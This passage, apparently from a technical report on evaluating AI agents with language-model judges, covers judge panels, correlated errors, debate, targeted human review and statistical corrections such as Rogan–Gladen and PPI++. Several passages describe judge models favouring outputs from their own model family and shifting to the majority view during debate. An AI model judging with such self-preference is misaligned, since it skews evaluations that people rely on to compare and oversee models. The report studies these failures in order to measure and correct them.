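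approval rate = g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻)

Suppose 90% of a model's feedback is valid (g = 0.90), and a judge approves 97% of valid feedback (v⁺ = 0.97) but rejects only 20% of invalid feedback (v⁻ = 0.20). The judge will then approve 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 95.3% of the feedback. When fourteen models judge fourteen models, there are 196 approval rates. The regression uses them to estimate 42 unknowns, which are g for each model and v⁺ and v⁻ for each judge. It is fitted to reproduce the approval rates while keeping the estimates close to the human labels, where those exist.

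Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because a high approval rate can come from either good feedback or a lenient judge. With human labels for one model's feedback, the regression matched the best veto. With labels for five models' feedback, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

The researchers describe this as a twofold improvement over the veto, but they are comparing the veto's largest error out of six (2.8 points) with the regression's average error over six tests (1.2 points). The six models were also very similar. Experts found 92.8% to 95.4% of the feedback valid for five of them and 86.5% for the other. Guessing that each model matches the average of the other five would give an average error of 2.3 points. The regression beats that guess, but six models are too few to show how well it would handle an unusual one. It also assumes that a judge's error rates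 are the same for every model it grades, which self-preference would violate.

### How much do judges' errors overlap?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

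The researchers also used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, since they got no credit for correctly answering questions where the key was wrong.

A common way to express the overlap is the effective number of judges:

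effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ̄)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. Ten judges count as ten independent judges if ρ̄ is 0 and as only one if ρ̄ is 1. The result can't exceed 1/ρ̄, however many judges the evaluator adds.

Kohli measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine judges from seven model families. In the main test, the judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation,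 at 0.60. Five judges were already equivalent to about 2.0 independent ones, so the last four added very little.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The panel is still useful when an evaluator lacks the labelled data needed to identify the best judge, because the average member was right on only 67.5% of the items in the main test. *Replacing Judges with Juries*, as Kohli describes it, compared its panel with the average judge, which explains much of the apparent conflict with these results. Some of the judges' shared errors may also be reasonable readings, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed on many items. However, even on items where at least 80% of them agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

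Newer models overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges to pick the better of two responses. "Average accuracy" in the table is the mean for the individual judges.

| Panel | Effective number | Average accuracy, RewardBench | Majority vote, RewardBench | Average accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority vote, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% | 71% | 68.0% |
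| Five small open-weight models | 2.3–2.8 | 66% | 70.5% | 65% | 69.0% |
| Six leading and five small models | 3.1–3.8 | 78% | 91.5% | 67% | 71.3% |

The errors of the three leading models had a correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench. On the safety questions in PKU-SafeRLHF, their majority vote was less accurate than the average member. Adding small models increased the panel's effective number, which measures how much independent evidence it provides, but on RewardBench the mixed panel was still less accurate than the three leading models alone. A weak judge's evidence can be independent and still be mostly noise.

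The lack of independence between judges' votes matters most when an evaluator tests whether one agent is better than another. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but the ten votes on each pair are not independent observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference was statistically significant when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each pair once.

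Choosing judges from different model families helps less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs among 15 open-weight models on simple true or false claims, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit is small because, under the formula, a 0.1 drop in correlation at low error rates reduces the share of errors both judges make by only about one percentage point. Choosing a more accurate judge can easily matter more.

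These correlations come from short classification tasks and pairwise choices. They may differ for long analytical reports, where judges can make more kinds of errors.

### Panels that search for errors

The strongest result in favour of panels comes from judges that list errors in a long text. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of such judges on 200 solutions to competition-level maths problems. People had marked every faulty step in these solutions. Each judge independently listed the defects it found, giving the step, a description, a severity and a supporting quotation for each. A moderator then merged the lists, either directly or after a debate.

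The researchers scored the results with balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps caught and the share of sound steps approved. Three runs of one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 82.3 after debate, while its best single run scored about 69. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 alone. A panel of five different small and medium-sized models scored 80.8, 15.4 points above its best member.

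A simple majority vote caught only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps, because judges seldom listed the same one, and it scored 9 to 26 points below the merged verdicts. Accepting every defect that any judge had listed captured most of the panel's benefit. This rule is the veto from the three-judge example, and it works well when each judge misses many errors but rarely reports a false one.

That also helps explain why the panel could gain so much from three copies of the same model. A judge reading a long solution may detect different faults on each run, so rereading helps, though it can't recover an error that the model misses every time. The panel added little to a judge that was already good. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 alone, and a five-judge panel that included it scored 84.4.

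**What the panel costs.** Panels of cheap models can cost less than one expensive judge.

| Judge or panel | Model calls | Cost for 200 solutions | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 200 | $79.13 | 73.7 |
| Three GPT-OSS-120B runs, merged directly | 800 | $6.50 | 80.3 |
| Three GPT-OSS-120B runs, with debate | 2,173 | $12.35 | 82.3 |

Debate added two points, which is within the statistical uncertainty, and nearly doubled the cost. Three judges were enough for most panels, coming within 1.3 points of the full five, but the panel of small and medium-sized models lost 4.0 points.

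The score measures only whether a judge pointed to the right step, so a judge could earn credit for a wrong explanation, as happened with the replaced internet standards. The costs also leave out the time people spend on false alarms, which can easily be worth more than a few cents per report.

### Taking the lower of two scores

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used the lowest-score rule on open-ended findings. Agents explained what 163 components do inside 84 small models. Each model implements a known program, so the researchers knew the right answers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro separately rated every explanation as incorrect (0), partially correct (1) or correct (2), and the lower rating counted.

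The researchers give two reasons for the rule. In their setting, crediting a false explanation does more harm than undervaluing an incomplete one. The rule should also limit self-preference, since the two models used as judges were among the four that powered the agents.

Two people checked the scores by rating 68 component descriptions and the agents' summaries of ten whole tasks, without knowing which agent had written them.

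| Cohen's kappa | Component descriptions | Task summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Between the lower model score and the lower human score | 0.76 | 0.80 |

This is good agreement for open-ended explanations. But the researchers applied the same rule to the human ratings. The comparison also doesn't show whether an average or a single judge would have agreed with people just as well.

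The rule prevents a biased judge from rewarding its own model's false descriptions, because the other judge's 0 overrides its 1, but it can still leave that model with an advantage on correct ones. Suppose each judge independently marks down a correct description 20% of the time, but never one from its own model. A correct description from an outside agent then gets a 1 only if both judges score it correctly, which happens 64% of the time. One from an agent built on either judge's model does so 80% of the time, because only the other judge might mark it down.

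The agent built on Gemini scored highest on both measures that used judges, narrowly for descriptions and more clearly for summaries. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at assigning components to categories, which software could score without a judge. The judged and unjudged measures test different skills, so this is at most a hint of bias.

### Does debate correct shared mistakes?

Most of the evidence suggests that debate adds little to the judges' initial independent votes, though it could help if a judge that notices an error persuades the others. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found a majority vote as effective as debate on seven benchmarks. Its proposed explanation is a theoretical model in which an agent's belief in the correct answer stays the same, on average, from one round to the next, so discussion changes individual agents' beliefs without moving the group towards the correct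 answer. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small judges, the best three-judge vote beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points, and every debate scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below its strongest member.

Debate can also make bias worse. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two answers, read a critic's objections and decide again. They repeated the process after swapping the answers, lengthening one or adding a claim that most people preferred one, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, swapping the answers left 82% of verdicts unchanged before the debate but only 72% after one round. Every combination of judge and critic became less consistent on every bias tested, and further rounds didn't restore the original consistency.

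Some of that drop may be noise, because the prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, and a judge that changes its mind at random also becomes less consistent. But the choice of critic clearly made a difference. GPT-4o mini's consistency rose from 79% to 83% after three rounds with a critic modified to ignore the order of the answers, but fell to 65% with an ordinary copy of itself as critic. Meta-judges, which read independent verdicts without a discussion, were about as consistent as single judges.

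Debate fails to correct errors partly because judges tend to join the majority. When three-judge panels of the same model deliberated in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), accuracy fell from 97.1% to 84.7% among judges that started with a correct belief and rose from 3.9% to 15.3% among those that started with a false one. Expanding the panels to seven judges didn't significantly change their accuracy.

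In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) studied seven judges from different providers as they assessed computer programs. On 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the judges were unanimous 39.5% of the time at first and 95.2% after seeing each other's verdicts and reasons once. The panel's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Of the verdicts that changed, 96% moved towards the majority the judge had just seen.

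The arguments seem to have mattered little. In a matched test, asking each judge to reconsider without seeing the others' verdicts produced 80% of the rise in unanimity, and showing it the verdicts without reasons produced 92%. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also found that debate improved little on the initial vote but consistently increased the share of questions on which every agent gave the same wrong answer.

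The small gains from debate in *Reasoning Jury* are a partial exception. Its judges argued about specific steps and quotations, which may give a lone judge with good evidence a better chance of persuading the others than discussing yes-or-no verdicts would.

### Choosing what people should check

Even when a panel can't settle a finding, a close vote may show that a human should check it. Before the debate, Shu's judges split four to three on 98 of all 600 programs. The majority was right on 65.3% of those, compared with 85.5% of the others. A reviewer who checked only the 98 close votes, 16% of the programs, would find about 32% of the panel's errors, about twice as many as in a random sample of the same size.

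A split vote of any size is a much weaker sign of error. Across the 291 programs, the panel's initial error rate was 9% when the vote was split and 7% when it was unanimous. Shu emphasises that two-thirds of the initial errors came with a split vote, but about 60% of all the programs had one. After three rounds of debate, all 22 remaining errors were unanimous, so disagreement no longer flagged any of them. An evaluator who wants both a debate and a list of doubtful findings should therefore save the judges' independent verdicts before the debate.

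In Kohli's main test, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and split ones 63.1%. Reviewing every split verdict would catch about 90% of the errors but require reading 68% of the items. For the student programs, a reviewer who read all the feedback on which the judges disagreed would read roughly 44% of it and see nearly three-quarters of the invalid items. The reviewer would miss the rest because all 14 judges had approved them. Insights Generator's two judges agreed closely, but they could also share errors, because both seemed to reward reports for having more findings.

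Contradictions can expose some of these shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each judge separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "network tickets take the longest to close" and "some other category takes longer". Only one can be true, so if two judges accept both, they have made the same mistake. In the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test. The check misses errors when judges consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as those of judges who are right. To find those errors, people also have to check a random sample of the findings that every judge approved.

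## Can a small set of human labels correct a judge's scores?

People can check a random sample of findings to identify the judge's individual errors and measure how often it errs. An evaluator can then use those error rates to correct the judge's scores on the findings that nobody checked. A sample used this way is called a calibration set.

### The correction

The formula uses two rates, with "correct" as the positive label. Sensitivity is the share of correct findings that the judge approves, or one minus its false-alarm rate. Specificity is the share of wrong findings that it flags, or its error-detection rate. Suppose people label 100 findings correct and 100 wrong, and the judge approves 90 of the correct ones and flags 70 of the wrong ones. Its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7.

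If a share θ of an agent's findings is correct, the judge approves most of those and some of the wrong ones:

judged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The regression that Jain and colleagues used starts from the same equation. Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

judged share = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

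θ = (judged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies it to two agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Judged correct | 78% | 60% | 18 points |
| Corrected | (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 80% | (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% | 30 points |

The judge is nearly right about agent A but overrates agent B by ten points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two rates and shows that such a judge overrates an agent when less than 75% of its findings are correct and underrates it when more than 75% are. The judge's scores therefore make agents look more alike than they are.

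### Choosing a judge

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. The judge shrinks the expected gap between two agents to J times its true size, and J is 0.6 here. If J is zero, the judge gives every agent the same expected score and the formula divides by zero, so *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes that case.

Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. Raw agreement may rank them differently, because it can be high even for a judge that approves everything and so has a J of zero. The two safety judges described earlier have J values of 0.61 and 0.49. A true gap of ten points between two models' violation rates would appear as about six points with the first judge and five with the second, although the second has higher raw agreement.

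Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models in 75.2% of these choices, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest raw agreement. The simulation drew each judge's rates at random from the whole range, so about half the judges were worse than guessing. Real candidate judges are probably more alike, so the advantage may differ.

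A judge with a higher J can also be less useful if its verdicts are noisier. In another example from Collot and colleagues, one judge caught 50 of 200 violations and raised 20 false alarms on 800 acceptable responses, while the other caught 40 and raised no false alarms. They prefer the first, whose J is 0.225 against 0.20. But the first judge would need almost 30% more responses than the second to tell a model with a 20% violation rate from one with 25%. Balanced accuracy is a better guide than raw agreement, but when two judges are this close, it can pick the one that needs more responses.

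### How uncertain is a corrected score?

The correction restores the exact figures only if the evaluator knows the judge's rates exactly. In practice the rates come from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from the judged findings and from the labels:

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the judged share, n is the number of judged findings, Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong findings in the calibration set. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance in each direction. The published version adds minor adjustments for small samples.

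Suppose the judge grades 1,000 of agent B's findings and approves 60%. An interval that ignores the judge's errors runs from 57% to 63% and misses the true value of 50%. Correcting for those errors with the 200 calibration labels gives an interval from 39% to 60%, which contains the true value but is more than three times as wide. Having the judge grade more findings barely narrows this interval, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about nine points on each side.

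In simulations with the same judge and sample sizes, Lee and colleagues found that the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true value, except at a few levels of accuracy. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the correction on real judgments from Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of chatbot answers. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates were reliable but 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to distinguish models with similar win rates.

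**Dividing the labels.** An evaluator can narrow the interval by labelling more of whichever kind of finding contributes more uncertainty. For a fairly accurate judge, Lee and colleagues recommend roughly this ratio:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

For agent A, with a judged share of 78%, this means about 66 wrong findings and 134 correct ones out of 200. For agent B, it means 107 wrong and 93 correct. They suggest first labelling about ten of each to roughly estimate the rates.

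Nobody knows which findings are wrong until someone labels them. If 7.5% are wrong, as in the feedback on student programs, people would have to label about 880 findings to get 66 wrong ones. Choosing findings that the judge has flagged would be quicker but would overstate the judge's specificity. Planting errors would also be quicker, but the judge may catch planted errors more or less often than real ones.

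### How many labels can a judge save?

People who label 200 of agent B's findings could also ignore the judge and simply report the share they found correct. The margin would be about seven points, compared with nine for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues likewise found that, on Chatbot Arena, human labels alone gave less variable estimates than correcting any of the seven judges they compared. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the judges that came closest to improving on human labels alone, and on an easier benchmark even GPT-4.1 mini did so.

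Another method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of labels from the agent under test. It takes the judge's average score on all findings and adds the average difference (human label minus judge's verdict) on the labelled ones. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The table compares the methods for agent B, assuming 200 labels and an unlimited number of judged findings.

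| Method | Margin of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±9 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points |

With PPI++, the 200 labels give an estimate about as precise as 320 labels would give without the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better with a random sample of labels and yes-or-no verdicts. The verdicts can save at most a share ρ² of the labels, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels. They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right about the agent's findings no more often than the agent is right, so such a judge can save at most half the labels, however many findings it grades.

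This is because the judge then makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong findings to detect. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 findings are correct, and the judge gives the right verdict on 90 of the 100. In the best case, all ten mistakes are false alarms. The judge then flags 20 findings, only half of which are wrong, so ρ² is 0.44 and the judge saves 44% of the labels. In the worst case, all ten mistakes are missed errors, which means the judge approves every finding and saves no labels.

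This result also limits the Rogan–Gladen correction. When every agent needs its own calibration set, the correction gives a narrower interval than the labels alone only if ρ² is above 0.5. A judge no better than the agent can't reach that level.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on a multiple-choice test and on MT-Bench. The judges never saved more than half the labels, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the agent, so improving both won't remove it. A judge can save more than half the labels if grading is easier than doing the task. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises from half the labels to three-quarters. Matching findings to a reference is often easier than producing them. The published recall counts in *GRID* give a ρ² of about 0.56.

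### Using bounds on the error rates

With few labels, estimates of the judge's rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the agent's failure rate and the judge's two rates together, but keeps the judge's rates within set bounds. It picks the combination within those bounds that makes the observed labels and verdicts most likely.

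The bounds still come from human labels. If people label 20 findings as wrong and the judge flags 14 of them, the method's default bounds for specificity are about 0.57 and 0.79. These bounds form a 75% credible interval, so there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the true rate lies outside them. Narrower bounds reduce random variation but increase the risk of a bias that more data won't remove. When few findings are wrong, a mistake about the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate more than an equal mistake about specificity, by a factor of about nine when the failure rate is 10%.

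In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. If the error is mostly random, a 9% reduction is about what 10% more labels would achieve. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence and set separate bounds for each group lowered the error by up to about 30%. Both gains were largest when labels were scarce, but the method still needs a calibration set.

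### When error rates differ between agents

The main practical advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that one calibration set works for many agents, even if they differ in how often they are correct. Basic prediction-powered inference doesn't have this advantage. If an evaluator calibrated it on agent A, whose judged share is two points too low, it would add two points to agent B's judged share of 60% and report 62%, when the true share is 50%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give 50%, but only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both agents.

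Self-preference breaks that condition. Suppose two agents each get 60% of their findings right, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct findings from both. It catches 70% of the first agent's errors but only 50% of the second's, because the second runs on the same model as the judge. The raw scores are 66% and 74%. Correcting both with the first agent's rates gives 60% and 73%. The false lead grows from 8 points to 13 because dividing by J enlarges differences caused by the judge's bias as well as real ones.

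*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large judged the answers. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration set | −8.9 | −33.0 |
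| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration sets | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09 for Gemma. The shared correction made an already wrong result much worse, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. Separate calibration sets removed this false certainty but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern, so bias toward a model family can't fully explain it.

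Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each agent and checking whether the difference between the two values could be zero. The check flags a clear problem in biology but none in maths, where the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically equal. The check also needs labels for every agent, which reduces the saving from a shared calibration set.

### When the judge flags nothing

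In the study of the coffee-ordering agent, the release gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When a judge passes every conversation, the Rogan–Gladen formula always returns a corrected pass rate of 100% or more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without separate human data, finding zero flags puts no limit on the true defect rate.

That is true of their gate, which ignored the quality scores. Zero flags can be informative if people have already measured the judge's specificity. Suppose a judge catches 20% of faulty conversations and never raises a false alarm. If it flags none of 100 conversations, the true share of faulty ones is unlikely to exceed about 15%.

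The corrected estimate is also imprecise when the judge flags a few conversations. If that judge flagged 10% of conversations, the corrected share of faulty conversations would be 50%. If it also had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the corrected share would be 33%. Zhang and colleagues had not measured their gate's false-alarm rate, so they present similar figures only as an illustration.

Correction can also fail when there are too few labels of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, so the estimate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero, and the study kept the raw rates as its main results. The labelling form also showed people the judge's verdict, which may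 have made the judge look more accurate than it was.

### Correcting a matcher

The same formula works for a matcher, with "match" in place of "correct". Kim, Yoon and colleagues used it in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) to measure how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 87.1% of the matches and 96.8% of the non-matches.

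After correction, 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers. These figures imply that the matcher originally reported about 21% and 6%. The correction hardly changed the AI figure but nearly halved the human one, because false matches make up a large share of reported matches when true matches are rare.

The corrected overlap between human reviewers is also sensitive to a few matching errors. The published percentages imply that the matcher wrongly matched three of 94 non-matching pairs. If it had wrongly matched five, the corrected overlap would be about 1%, and if it had wrongly matched only one, the overlap would be about 6%. AI reviewers overlap much more in either case, provided the matcher's error rates are similar for human and AI criticisms.

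For finding recall, people should label the same decision that the score counts, which is whether anything in the report covers a given reference. Error rates for single pairs understate how often a reference that the agent missed is counted as found. With 12 findings per report and a 3.2% chance of a false match for each, a missed reference has about a 32% chance of at least one false match, if the errors are independent. The correction also does not change the reference set, so the true Friday finding still lowers the agent's precision.

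### Averages and single findings

The correction changes an agent's total without showing which verdicts were wrong. Of the findings that the example judge approves, 92% of agent A's and 75% of agent B's are correct, but the formula doesn't identify the incorrect ones.

The correction also fails on a single report. If the judge approves all five findings about the support tickets, including the false one about network tickets, the corrected share is (1 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 117%. If the judge flags one finding, the corrected share is 83%, whether that finding is the false one about network tickets or the true one about Friday.
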